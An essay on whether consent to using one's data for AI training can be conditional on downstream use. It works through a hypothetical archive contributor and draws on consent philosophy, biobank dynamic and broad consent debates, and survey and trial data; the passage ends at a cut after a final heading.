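# Can consent to AI training be conditional on how the data is used downstream?

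## What it means to put a condition on consent

Conditional consent to AI training is agreement to let others use one's health records, voice, image or writing to build an AI model, but only on certain terms. The terms may limit who uses the material, what they use it for, or how they behave afterwards. The idea is much older than AI. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to wartime medical atrocities, made voluntary consent a basic requirement of medical research on people, and research archives commonly attach terms to the data they share. AI training differs because a model built from the material can pass through many organisations and be used for purposes that nobody had in mind when the person agreed. Philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and archivists disagree about whether the terms can still apply as the model is passed on and reused, and about whom they bind.

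### From the contributor to the user

Suppose Joan, a retired bus driver with lupus, gives three recorded interviews to an archive of patients' accounts of illness. She is a contributor, a person whose data, voice, image or writing others use. The archive asks whether it may share the recordings for AI training, and she agrees on two conditions. No model may misrepresent her, for instance by imitating her voice to say things she never said. A person must also review any decision about a patient that a model helps to make.

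Real archives of this kind do set terms. TalkBank's *Ground Rules* cover a shared collection of recorded speech that includes people with dementia and aphasia. Registered companies may use the data to develop algorithms, but they may not put the data themselves into models. Health Experience Insights (HEXI) at the University of Oxford publishes videos of patients and bars their use for advertising or purely commercial purposes, as its *Using health experiences in teaching* explains. Both sets of terms come from the archive, not from the person on the recording. Redistributing TalkBank's recordings on the web requires case-by-case permission from the "corpus contributor", the researcher who supplied them. Joan wants to set her own terms, which these archives do not obviously let her do.

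Her archive accepts them and puts her interviews into a dataset with several hundred others. A model developer obtains the dataset under a data use agreement, the contract between a data holder and whoever receives the data. The developer trains a language model and sells access to a company that makes software for clinics. That company adapts the model to summarise patients' notes and suggest whom to see first, and a nurse in a town Joan has never visited uses it. This arrangement is ordinary. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses nearly the same example, in which one organisation develops a language model and the developer of a healthcare app fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data).

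Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work; the recipient is downstream. The terms are relative, so Joan's developer is downstream of the archive and upstream of the software company. For Joan, downstream use is anything that anyone does with her data, or with a model trained on it, after the archive receives it. Cen and colleagues describe the supply chain as a network with loops, in which data from users often flows back to improve the models upstream. They mapped about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but warn that the map omits private deals, which could easily include the contract between Joan's archive and the developer.

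Joan has dealt only with the archive. The developer may not know her name, and the clinic has no reason to think about an archive. Whatever they owe her has to reach them through documents that she did not sign. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) explains that people consent when researchers collect their brain recordings, and data use agreements are then supposed to carry that consent forward. These agreements vary widely, from bans on re-identifying participants to open permission for "future research on health and disease", sometimes including commercial use. Developers also combine datasets that different teams collected for different purposes, so a single model can be trained on data under many incompatible sets of terms.

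### Limits, promises and cancelling conditions

On one influential account, consent is a waiver of a claim, which is a right that puts someone else under a duty. An archive that publishes Joan's interviews without her agreement wrongs her. Her agreement lifts the duty only for the act she agreed to and leaves her other claims in place. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill defended a waiver model in their 2007 book *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, against the theory that informed consent is a matter of disclosure. The legal philosopher Karamvir Chadha starts from a similar picture in *Conditional Consent* (2021) and sets out the requirements for a valid waiver. The person must perform an act of consent, such as saying yes. She must be a competent adult whom nobody has coerced or deceived into it. What the other party then does must fall within the scope of what she agreed to.

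The simplest condition limits the scope of consent. Joan lets developers use her recordings to train a model that summarises interviews, but not one that imitates her voice. A developer that builds the voice clone wrongs her just as it would if she had refused outright. The limit applies to everyone, because her original claim over the recordings did, so someone who finds them on a lost laptop has no permission either.

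A promise given in exchange for permission works differently from a condition. Joan might say yes without qualification, and the archive might promise in return to deal only with developers who insist on human review. If the archive breaks its promise, Joan has still permitted the training. She can complain about the broken promise only to the archive, because the developer promised her nothing. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, draw a similar distinction between consent that opens access to something protected and consent that creates mutual obligations.

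Chadha isolates a kind of condition whose failure cancels the permission altogether. In one of the paper's examples, Aliyah tells Beau on Monday that if he visits his mother on Wednesday, she hereby consents to his entering her apartment on Friday. If Beau skips the visit, Aliyah has not consented to anything, and he has no permission to enter on Friday. Visiting his mother is not part of entering the apartment, so it is awkward to call this a limit on which entry she allowed. Conditional promises work the same way. Someone who says "if you do the laundry today, I promise to mow the lawn tomorrow" has promised nothing if the laundry isn't done.

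In practice, it can be hard to tell a promise from a cancelling condition. Chadha's main subject is the English law of sexual consent, including *Linekar*, a case in which a woman agreed to sex on condition that the man pay her £25 afterwards. He left without paying. The court held that her consent was valid, but Chadha argues that it was not, because the condition had failed. Most commentators take the condition to have been payment, while others take it to have been the man's promise to pay, in which case he met it as soon as he promised. A consent form can have the same ambiguity. "On condition that a person reviews each decision" and "on condition that the developer undertakes to have a person review each decision" look interchangeable, but a developer who signs the undertaking and then ignores it has met only the second condition.

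### Which kind of condition Joan has set

In another of Chadha's examples, Penelope wrongly believes she owns a pen and gives Quintin permission to use it. Her permission has no effect, because the pen belongs to Rex and people can waive only the claims they have. Joan's voice and her account of her illness are plausibly hers in the relevant sense, so she can permit some uses of them and refuse others. The misrepresentation condition fits well as a limit on her permission.

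The review condition is harder to classify because it concerns the care of strangers. If anyone has a claim to a human reviewer, it would seem to be the patient whose case is being decided. Some philosophers would say that this does not matter, because they accept what Chadha calls the Conjunction Thesis: anyone who has a claim against one thing happening also has a claim against that thing happening together with anything else. On this view, since Joan has a claim against training on her interviews, she also has a claim against that training combined with unreviewed decisions about patients, and she can keep that claim while waiving the rest. Others deny the thesis because they think a person's claims extend only to what she can reasonably demand of others, or to matters within her own legitimate discretion. For them the review condition cannot be a limit, so if it affects her permission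 at all, it does so as a cancelling condition. Chadha takes no side on the thesis, and concludes that a breach of either kind of condition leaves the other party without consent.

The cancelling version has an odd result when applied to AI. Suppose the developer trains its model in March, and two years later one clinic stops reviewing the software's suggestions. If Joan's permission depended on review everywhere, she never consented, and the developer trained on her interviews without permission, although it did nothing different and could not have known. Chadha's account allows that a person can act without consent and not be to blame, but nobody in the chain could tell on a given day whether the permission existed. Chadha leaves open whether every proposition can serve as a condition of this kind, because some would have unacceptable results, and leaves contexts beyond sexual consent to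 later work. The review condition probably works better as a promise from a named organisation, which is sturdier but binds only that organisation.

Joan's power to refuse is broader than either device. The philosopher Hallie Liberto, whose work Chadha discusses, holds that people may decline to waive a claim because of any feature of the situation, including features over which they have no claim. Joan may refuse to share her interviews just because she dislikes how clinics use software.

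### How much one agreement covers

Research ethics instead classifies consent by how many uses one agreement covers. Specific consent covers one described study or purpose, and researchers must seek consent again for the next one. Broad consent covers a range of future research that has not yet been specified, under stated oversight. Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, explain that an ethics committee usually checks each new use under broad consent against the original agreement. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, distinguish broad consent from general consent, which has no restrictions, but find no agreed standard for the boundary between them.

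Tiered consent lets contributors choose which categories of use they will support. In an example from *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, a donor might allow all future cancer research and nothing else. Dynamic consent is an ongoing digital process that lets contributors see proposed uses and change their choices. Wiertz and Boldt regard it as a platform that can support several kinds of consent, whereas the article *Dynamic consent* describes it as involving a new request for every study.

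All of these arrangements control which projects may go ahead, while Joan's conditions concern how a finished model and its users behave. A tier marked "lupus research only" would help a committee turn down an application from a car insurer, but it would not ensure that the clinic has a reviewer.

### What training does to the data

A model's output depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. To train a language model, a program shows it an example, such as a sentence from Joan's transcript with the next word hidden. The program compares the model's guess with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly so that its guess would be better. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The effect of Joan's interviews is spread across weights that everyone else's words have also adjusted.

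When training ends, the developer has a file of weights and no longer needs the examples. It can copy the file, sell it, let other companies adapt it, or run it on a machine that has never held Joan's recordings. If the archive deletes her interviews the next day, the model behaves exactly as before. The developer can also have the model write new examples and train a successor on those. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that the original work then no longer matters to the process.

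People can control their data without controlling the model trained on it, even in a well-resourced project. For the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst's exhibition *The Call*, fifteen British choirs worked with the Serpentine's Choral Data Trust on a dataset made for AI training. The trust had a data steward and took legal advice on its governance. According to *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026), the choirs consented to training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

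### What makes a condition enforceable

A condition on Joan's consent can be morally sound without protecting her. It is enforceable only if an identifiable party owes her a duty to honor it, someone can detect a breach, and a remedy exists.

The archive owes Joan a duty because it accepted her terms, but the developer and the clinic owe her one only if a contract or statute extends it to them. Breaches are also hard to detect. Joan might come across a clip of her cloned voice by accident, but she has no way of learning whether anyone in a distant clinic reads the software's suggestions. A remedy also has to reach whatever is doing the harm, and an order to delete the dataset leaves every copy of the model running.

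Some tools for putting conditions on consent fail from the start. CC Signals, a proposal from the licensing organisation Creative Commons, would let people attach preferences about AI to their work, including a request that any model trained on it be open to all. But Perry and colleagues point out that such a signal binds only those who choose to honour it.

### Three views of what consent can do

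One view is that each contributor should set the conditions, and that technology can make this practical. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, accept that opting in to training is a yes-or-no choice that gives no direct control over later use. They propose checking the conditions when somebody asks the model for something. Software would compare the request with what the rights holder has allowed, so a request for a speech in Joan's voice would have to meet her terms before the system generated it.

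Others argue that an institution or a community should set the conditions, because a standing body can track how data is used better than individuals can. In a biobank, a store of donated samples and health data, that body is often an access committee, which decides which researchers may use the collection and on what terms. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* makes part of this case by arguing against letting each donor choose from a menu of permitted uses. A donor who ticks "public research only" may be misled, since much medical research in public institutions involves private partners. Perry and colleagues want creative communities to have this authority over both datasets and trained models.

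Pistilli and Trevelin, of the AI company Hugging Face, defend the remaining view, that consent cannot govern what a model does. Their example is a voice actor who records for a text-to-speech system and permits audiobook narration. The same model could produce hate speech, political endorsements or financial advice in the actor's voice. They argue that nobody can foresee the outputs well enough to give informed consent to them, and that withdrawing consent comes too late because the trace of the data stays in the weights. On this view, Joan's signature can settle whether her interviews enter a training set, but what the software then does in the clinic needs some other form of control.

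## The case for conditions set by each contributor

Archives and biobanks keep material for decades, so a developer may train on it long after the contributor has forgotten the consent form. People who want each contributor to set the conditions argue that the form records only what she thought when she signed it. They believe she should keep some say for as long as others use her data, because they may use it for purposes she would admire or detest.

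Consent serves several interests that last as long as the data is in use. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, a Danish trial of consent by smartphone, begins with four. By agreeing or refusing, people can express a judgement on a project's purpose and methods, protect themselves from harm (including stigma attached to a group they belong to), control what they regard as private, and keep trusting the doctors who hold their records. Removing Joan's name from her transcripts would help with her privacy, but she would still have no say over the project's purpose, and people with lupus could still suffer if it went badly.

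People also change their minds. Van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues (2025), in *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, interviewed 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Twelve spoke well of broad consent, often as a way of giving something back, but many of the 22 disliked signing for long periods, which can run to 30 years in Europe. One member said that politics, data security and a person's own attitudes can change in that time. A representative was fairly confident that coded data was safe today but unsure whether AI would be able to identify the people in it within five years. The representative proposed "revolving consent", a broad permission that lapses unless the person renews it every five years.

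Some contributors want to consent with exceptions. Jane Kaye and colleagues, in *Dynamic consent* (2015), observe that biobanks often give donors only two options, to leave altogether or to accept every study the biobank approves. If Joan wants to help lupus researchers but not a company that clones voices, neither option lets her do that. Whether an archive is obliged to build a system for collecting contributors' conditions depends on their interest in having a say, but also on how the system works, what it costs and whether people use it.

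### How dynamic consent works

Kaye and colleagues proposed a personal web page that links each contributor to the researchers. Contributors can choose to be asked about every study, give broad consent, refuse consent, or give different answers for different kinds of research.

Contributors enrol first, preferably with a person available to answer questions. The RUDY study, a British register of people with rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, was one of the earliest projects to use the method. *The RUDY study platform* (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes how a researcher telephones each applicant, explains the study from a script and asks for verbal consent. The applicant returns a signed form and gets access to a private page showing her choices, such as whether researchers may see her health records, use her samples or contact her about other studies.

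The system stores those preferences, and software compares them with each new proposal. It can identify people who have already agreed to that kind of study and notify those who want to decide case by case. The settings determine what happens when someone doesn't reply. Teare, Hogg and colleagues explain in *The RUDY study* (2017) that when researchers add a new option to RUDY, every participant's answer is "no" until they change it.

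Whoever holds the data then needs to know what the contributor chose. Kaye and colleagues wanted to use encryption to bind machine-readable rules, called "sticky policies", to the data so that every copy carries them. They also proposed homomorphic encryption, which lets researchers compute a result from encrypted data without seeing the record. RUDY's arrangement is simpler. When a participant changes a preference, the permissions on their data change too, and the team uses these to determine what it may release when a researcher applies. A committee that includes patients also checks each application against what participants agreed to.

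A participant can withdraw as narrowly as she consented, for example by stopping the use of her spare tissue while staying in the rest of the study. But withdrawal only affects future use. RUDY keeps the affected samples and stops handing them out, and data that the team has already anonymised stays in use. If Joan changed her mind under the same rules, her archive would refuse the next developer, but the last one would keep its copy and its model. It is also difficult to offer one way of withdrawing across the EU, because member states' rules on consent and access differ widely, according to a European Commission assessment cited in *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data*.

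### Choosing in advance and choosing how to be asked

Tiered consent needs little of this machinery because the contributor chooses her categories once. According to *Participant Contributions to Person-Generated Health Data Research Using Mobile Devices*, these can cover named institutions and whether the data is identifiable, as well as kinds of research. Wiertz and Boldt note that some researchers recommend tiered consent for Africa, where a history of colonial exploitation makes broad consent especially awkward. They identify record-keeping as its weak point, because nobody can guarantee that later studies will respect each person's choices unless the institution has a clear process for storing them. One remedy is a standard, machine-readable vocabulary of permitted uses. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, publishes one called the Data Use Ontology.

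The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, in which people decide how and when they want to be asked for consent. A participant might give broad consent for research at public hospitals but require a separate request for anything that involves her genome or a private company. She might also refuse all further contact, though *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* points out that she could then miss studies she would have liked to join. A contributor to AI training data could use meta-consent to allow university research on lupus and require a request whenever anyone wants to use recordings of her voice.

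Andreas Bruns and Eva Winkler, ethicists at Heidelberg University Hospital, argue in a 2024 article, also called *Dynamic consent*, that if meta-consent is meant to fix the defects of broad consent, it should not offer broad consent as an option. This objection is decisive against anyone who thinks broad consent is too uninformed to count as consent. It has much less force against someone who thinks broad consent is valid but too coarse for some people, since those people can choose something else.

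A further variant, "dynamic meta consent", suits AI better than any of these. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* describes it as a system in which participants write rules and software uses them to approve or reject studies. A contributor who receives hundreds of requests from developers to use her recordings could not sensibly read them all, but she could write one rule about voice cloning.

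### What writers and patients ask for

*Creative Writers' Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models* (Gero, Desai and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed account of what contributors want from AI training. It draws on interviews of about an hour each with 33 novelists, poets, essayists, journalists and fan-fiction authors in the United States and Canada. The researchers asked how the writers reasoned about the use of their work and on what conditions, if any, they would allow it. They recruited participants through their own contacts, cold emails, recommendations and online forums, including forums for writers who already use AI, and deliberately sought variety. The interviews therefore show the range of conditions writers have in mind, but not how common each one is.

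Many of the conditions concerned the project as a whole. A poet said they would be much more interested in opting in if they knew what the result was for. Several writers would have gladly helped a model that taught people to read. Those who made a living from writing usually wanted payment, and many of the others would have let a non-profit use their work for free, but not a rich company. Some would hold back particular works because they were still earning from them or because the contents were too personal.

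Several of the writers worried about being taken out of context. One essayist and novelist had written throughout their gender transitions and did not mind people finding the early work online, where readers could see when it was written. If a model reproduced that work without the dates, it might be used as a weapon against their community. A Black writer feared that blending everyone's work would encourage a supposedly universal art that leaves out race, which would benefit white people in power. A novelist did not want their old books to fix them in a voice they hoped to outgrow. Joan's condition against misrepresentation would have to cover cases like these, because a model can misrepresent her using words she really said.

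The same writers doubted anyone could enforce their terms. The novelist might have agreed to training if nobody could use the model to compete with them, but expected users to lie about what they were writing. Another writer thought auditors might be able to check the big companies but not the many people releasing small models. Some also felt that one book was too small a part of the training data to give its author bargaining power, and a journalist who thought their share might be 23 cents did not want the money.

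In late 2024 the MIT Press asked about 6,000 of its authors whether, and on what conditions, they would support licensing their books to train language models. More than 850 replied, or roughly one in seven. Brand, Carrera and colleagues (Brand directs the Press) report that 50 per cent supported licensing or were open to it under certain conditions, chiefly payment and reliable attribution. About 10 per cent were undecided. Only 3 per cent would allow wholly unregulated use, and another 3 per cent would require credit but not consent or payment. The remaining third or so presumably includes the author who answered "HELL NO". Many respondents worried that a model would misrepresent them, and one wrote that "ChatGPT may confidently claim that I said/wrote something that I have not."

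The larger survey had 13,574 respondents, all members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects royalties for writers in the UK. According to Publishers Weekly, members were not necessarily against training if they had given permission (91 per cent), were paid fairly (96 per cent) and were credited (87 per cent). But 77 per cent did not know whether anyone had used their work. About 81 per cent would welcome a collective licence, and 72 per cent wanted the right to opt out of it. Those two results don't fully support either side, since these writers would let a body negotiate for them as long as each could still leave.

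Neither survey represents writers in general. Authors with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer the MIT Press, but those could be the angriest authors or the ones hoping for income. ALCS collects money for its members and argues for licensing, and *Publishers Weekly* gives no response rate. More importantly for Joan, the respondents write for publication and think about rights and fees. The older evidence from medical research is more divided. *Research participants' perceptions and views on consent for biobank research* reviews a study in which 59.8 per cent of 279 participants wanted some limit on their consent and 29.7 per cent wanted researchers to contact them about every new project. In another study, 85.9 per cent were content to let regional ethics committees decide how researchers used their blood.

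### What people did when they had the choice

Surveys record what people say they want. Dynamic consent has now run for long enough, in several countries, to show what they do.

The longest-running example is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), which recruited 13,393 adults in a rural valley in northern Italy between 2011 and 2018. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, explain that participants must agree to some terms, such as biobanking, in order to join. They may refuse to share data with outside partners or through research databases, and they choose what happens to their samples if they die or lose capacity.

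Only 42 people (0.31 per cent) refused to share with research partners, and 190 (1.42 per cent) refused to share with databases. Participants differed more over what should happen after their death, with 653 asking the study to destroy their samples and data and 1,161 asking it to anonymise them. Over the whole period 22 participants, about one in 600, changed an answer, and half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent. Changes were also rare in RUDY. Of the 380 people who had joined by March 2016, one had withdrawn and two had changed their choices.

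These figures may mean that people were content, or that they signed and forgot. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who run the study they are assessing, favour the first reading. When they surveyed some of the participants in 2014, people valued being able to change their choices, though almost none ever did. They also suggest that some of those who refused to share data might not have joined, or might have dropped out, if sharing had been compulsory. If so, the option to refuse mattered more than the small number of refusals suggests.

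Australian results are less encouraging. Australian Genomics, a national research network, built a consent website called CTRL and offered it to 600 people in a study of inherited heart conditions. CTRL was optional, since everyone had already consented to the main study. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91 people registered. Of the 86 whose visits the team could track, 67 logged in only once. Nobody came back to change an answer between March 2020 and July 2022. Fifty-eight people had asked for a notice every time researchers shared their data. By the time of the evaluation, the team had sent notices to 50 of them, and none logged in afterwards.

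The people who did register, however, trusted universities far more than companies, and a much larger study found the same pattern. It used a version of CTRL adapted for a national project that screened couples for the chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 participants, of whom 4,288 (23.5 per cent) answered detailed questions about future research.

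| Who may use samples and data | Heart study, 91 people | Couples' screening, 4,288 people |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 82.4% yes | 78.2% yes |
| Not-for-profit organisations | 80.2% yes | 78.0% yes |
| Government | 70.3% yes | 59.2% yes |
| Companies | 45.1% yes | 33.7% yes |

These are the best available figures on whether people would put conditions on their consent if a form let them, and most would do so for use by companies. CHRIS participants may have looked so much more generous because their question concerned research partners under binding agreements and did not single out companies.

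The other 76.5 per cent of the screening participants gave broad consent, but this doesn't show that they preferred it, because most of them never saw the alternative. The website put the detailed questions on a separate page marked optional, below the link to the test result, and 91 per cent of the web users who made no choice had not opened it. A different system showed everybody the questions in sequence, and 75 of the 86 people who enrolled through it answered them. So did all 132 who enrolled with a member of staff beside them. These groups are small, and most of the 86 used the other system because of a technical fault, but the gap is too wide to ignore.

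Participants in the screening project also changed their minds more than those in CHRIS, with 282 people making 1,785 changes. Most of the changes came within an hour of the first answer and look like second thoughts. More than half turned "unsure" into "yes", while 168 turned a "yes" into a "no". But 42 people changed 202 answers in the week after their test result, and 43 people changed 219 after an email warned that the website would soon close. News of two large data breaches at Australian companies prompted just one person to make changes. People seem to reconsider when the project itself gives them a reason to look at their choices, so a project may record few changes because it sent participants few messages worth opening.

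None of the Australian questions were about how people should act on the results, so the answers do not show what respondents think of a condition like Joan's requirement of human review.

### Fatigue, exclusion, cost and bias

Critics of dynamic consent expect people to tire of repeated requests and start clicking without thinking. Kaye and colleagues reply that participants can give broad consent, ask for fewer messages or take a break during a bad spell of illness. Haas and colleagues conclude that there was no fatigue in the heart study, because more than nine in ten of those who registered completed all the questions and nobody asked for less contact. But the study is a weak test of fatigue, because only five people had received as many as two notices, while a popular voice dataset might generate two a week.

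Exclusion is a more serious worry, since people already under-represented in research may also be the least likely to manage an online account. CHRIS kept paper materials and a telephone line after a 2014 survey found that older participants were less comfortable with the website. Kaye and colleagues suggest letting a relative or a clinic nurse help. Patients who registered for CTRL did not differ from the others in age or education, but the team had no reliable record of ethnicity. In the screening project, about 40 per cent of those who made detailed choices had a bachelor's degree, against 32 per cent of Australian adults. The participants were so comfortable with technology that the researchers could not study the problem.

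An institution also has to pay to buy or build the system, train its staff and write the content. It recovers some of that expense later because the system saves time. When RUDY began to recruit unaffected relatives, the team obtained fresh consent in two weeks, which could have taken about six months by post. After the heart study, though, Haas and colleagues asked how much anyone should invest in platforms that people rarely use. CTRL's code is free, but an archive with several hundred contributors would still have to spread the system's running costs over very few people.

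Refusals can also distort the data that remains. A company that honoured the answers in the screening study would lose about two-thirds of those who had made detailed choices, and the people it kept might differ from those it lost. The people who made detailed choices looked much like the other participants in their recorded characteristics, but the worried ones answered differently. Among couples who had contacted the team with questions about data, the 19 people who made detailed choices said yes to 26 per cent of the questions, against 66 per cent overall. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to work for everybody. But taking refusals seriously means accepting that problem, and those people would be no more willing if they were not asked.

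### Whether more choices respect people more

Bruns and Winkler go beyond the practical objections and ask why anyone should decide study by study at all. To let people know which studies are using their data, the biobank can publish a list and allow them to withdraw. As for control, they argue that having more choices does not make anyone more autonomous. In their example, Melvin lets one study use his genetic data and rejects another, perhaps because he pressed the wrong button or has an unconscious bias against the woman who leads the second study. Dynamic consent obliges the biobank to obey him in either case, and they deny that respect for autonomy requires this.

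Bruns and Winkler accept that the complaint also applies to informed consent in general, which protects thoughtless refusals along with thoughtful ones. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even for silly reasons. Liberto's view that people may withhold permission because of any feature of the situation would protect Melvin as well. But Bruns and Winkler can let Melvin keep his data to himself and still deny that the biobank must offer him a separate answer for each study, and they seem to be right about that. There is still a case for offering a few options that match good reasons people commonly have. Bruns and Winkler list distrust of corporations among those reasons, and judging by the Australian figures, it seems to be widespread.

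They also doubt that consent is the right tool for moral aims about research as a whole, such as correcting its neglect of women's health. Someone with that aim wants everyone's data to serve it, but consent gives her authority only over her own affairs. Joan's demand for human review is the same kind of aim.

Based on the German interviews, van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues proposed a compromise they call "dynamic broad consent". Patients would agree once, in general terms. An app would then tell them regularly which studies were using their data or planned to, and they could withdraw from everything or from a single study. Bruns and Winkler had described nearly the same arrangement a year earlier, as a broad consent that keeps donors informed. The idea has not yet been tested with the wider public. All 22 interviewees belonged to or represented patient organisations, and the 13 ordinary members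 came from two organisations that run their own registries. People who are less used to research, or have less access to technology, might want something else.

The main difference from RUDY is that a patient who ignores the app has agreed, whereas a RUDY participant who ignores a message about a new option has refused it. For ordinary medical research, this may be a reasonable way to spare people effort, because a later study can leave a patient's records out. For AI training, it means the notice of planned studies matters most, because if Joan first learns of a model from the list of finished projects, she can keep her interviews out of the next model, but the developer has already trained this one on them.

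## The case for conditions set by an institution or a community

Joan's archive learns of a developer's plans before training starts, because the developer has to ask for the recordings, while Joan may hear of them only afterwards. People who want an institution to set the conditions rely heavily on this difference in timing. Someone has to read each request when it arrives and have the power to refuse it, and a committee can do this more reliably than several hundred contributors who seldom open their messages. Most people who hold this view defend broad consent, which leaves each of these decisions to the committee.

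### What people accept when they give broad consent

The first argument for letting an institution or a community set the conditions is that nobody who enrols a donor today can describe the studies researchers will design in twenty years. Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research*, recall that biobanks did not expect anyone to sequence the whole genome of every sample they held, or drug companies to invest in collections started with public money. Dynamic consent handles such surprises by asking donors again each time. Pär Segerdahl complained on The Ethics Blog (2013) that researchers would then be free to come and go, while hundreds of thousands of donors would spend their lives as ethical gatekeepers "with their own login information".

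He was summarising *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013) by the Norwegian ethicists Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg, which makes two further objections to dynamic consent. People who receive regular messages about studies may come to think that the research is part of their own treatment, an error known as the therapeutic misconception. Dynamic consent also leaves each participant to judge privately whether a study is ethical, when a committee ought to judge it on everyone's behalf. The paper concludes that broad consent is still a good solution for biobanks that follow people over many years, but that it should borrow some of dynamic consent's communication tools.

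*Broad consent for biobanks is best* points out that the main danger to biobank donors is a leak of personal information, which depends much more on how the biobank stores and shares data than on any one study. Donors therefore learn more about the danger from a form that explains the biobank's policies than from a form for a single project. This argument applies less well to Joan, because the harm she fears most, a clone of her voice, depends on what a particular developer builds.

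Refusals can also damage a shared resource, because the people who refuse may differ from those who remain. Where few people refuse, as in South Tyrol, this damage looks small beside the effect of who enrolls in the first place. Grech and Pace (2026), in *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe*, note that UK Biobank invited about nine million people and enrolled around 500,000, who were healthier and better educated than the general population. Refusals would matter far more for use by companies, which the Australian participants were least willing to help. The argument is therefore strongest where people object most, which makes it uncomfortable.

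Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) argue in *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* that donors who cannot know which studies will follow are consenting to how those studies are governed. Sarah Boers also applied the idea to organoids, miniature organ-like tissues that scientists grow from a donor's cells. She shifts the ethical emphasis from the initial consent to the institution's continuing duties, which include designing for privacy, involving participants, sharing benefits and keeping up ethical oversight. Organoids are a useful comparison for AI models because both are valuable new products that others can trade long after the donor has given the cells or data. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes the donor's part as a considered decision to trust a governing group, and recommends that participants sit on it. *Better governance starts with better words* goes further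 and holds that consent is appropriate only where the governance is already sound.

### Who has the authority to set the terms

Sheehan and colleagues ask why participants should control the shape of research rather than only decide whether to join it. They compare three cases. Airline passengers choose whether to board, but they cannot redirect the plane once it has left the gate. Volunteers on an overseas aid programme accept the programme its organisers designed, because the people it serves would suffer if volunteers kept changing it. Customers in a sandwich shop choose their own fillings, because the choice concerns only them. Sheehan and colleagues think medical research resembles the aid programme, so researchers and an expert governance body should design the terms. Participants may accept or decline those terms and later withdraw from future use.

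This reasoning depends on the purpose of research. Sheehan and colleagues describe research as a social effort to improve the health of future patients, which needs training and long-term cooperation. A university can describe its work this way, and so can Joan's archive. A company that sells software to clinics also has expertise, but expertise in building models does not entitle it to decide what may be done with Joan's voice. The argument therefore supports the archive's authority to set terms for the developer, but not the developer's authority to set its own.

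Joan's review condition also works better as a term set by the archive than as part of her own permission. The archive may decline to supply a developer for reasons of general policy, and as a party to the contract it can demand a promise that clinics will review the software's suggestions.

### Whether broad consent is still consent

Critics reply that a person who doesn't know what she is agreeing to has not consented. Bjørn Hofmann, in *Broadening consent*, raises this objection against the ethicists Mats Hansson, Gert Helgesson and their colleagues, who had accepted broad consent as long as the biobank handles information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies.

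Hofmann thinks these safeguards are either impossible to guarantee or too weak to matter. Nobody can promise that information will be harmless before knowing what it will reveal. Swedish investigators, for example, identified the killer of the foreign minister Anna Lindh using a sample from a diagnostic biobank for an inherited disease. Donors can withdraw only if they know they are taking part, and telling them enough to decide would amount to seeking specific consent again. Ethics boards also make mistakes. A Norwegian committee approved a study that tested newborns for diabetes genes but later turned out to have breached the rules on genetic testing.

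Hofmann's deeper complaint is about autonomy, which is usually taken to require understanding. He argues that a person can be free to sign anything without the signature being an autonomous choice. Hansson and colleagues had also suggested that biobanks could use samples given for cancer research in other research, because the donors had not refused it. Hofmann asks whether someone who agrees to give £900 to cancer research has also let the charity take £9,000, since she evidently approves of the cause. He would allow people to authorise future research on limited knowledge, with outside review and a right to withdraw, but he objects to calling this consent because the word suggests that somebody has already dealt with the ethical problems.

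Defenders of broad consent reply that a broad choice can be informed. *The Biobank Consent Debate* argues that a donor knows enough if she is told truthfully what kinds of use and user to expect. Sheehan and colleagues compare her to someone who asks a friend to order for her in a restaurant. She needs to know how the friend will choose and what he knows of her tastes, but she doesn't need to read the menu. This answers the charge that broad consent is inherently uninformed, but it does not excuse the £9,000, because under either view an institution that goes beyond the stated scope of a permission is acting without consent. Dutch ethics boards seem to draw the line in the same place. According to *Governing the research-care divide in clinical biobanking*, they generally reject blanket consent and require a defined research area with continuing oversight.

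*Broad consent for biobanks is best* concedes part of Hofmann's case. It imagines a donor who agrees to cancer research on the unspoken assumption that nobody will clone human tissue. If cloning later becomes a standard technique in the field, the biobank will use her sample because it has no record of her assumption. The example is aimed at tiered consent, but the article accepts that broad consent can also draw people into studies they would have refused. It proposes that biobanks state the values that will guide their decisions, keep participants informed, and check, separately from the ordinary ethics review, that each study falls within what people agreed to. This "deep" broad consent is close to what Hofmann would call authorisation. Apart from the word, the remaining dispute is over whether the overseers do their job.

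### How a promise becomes a rule

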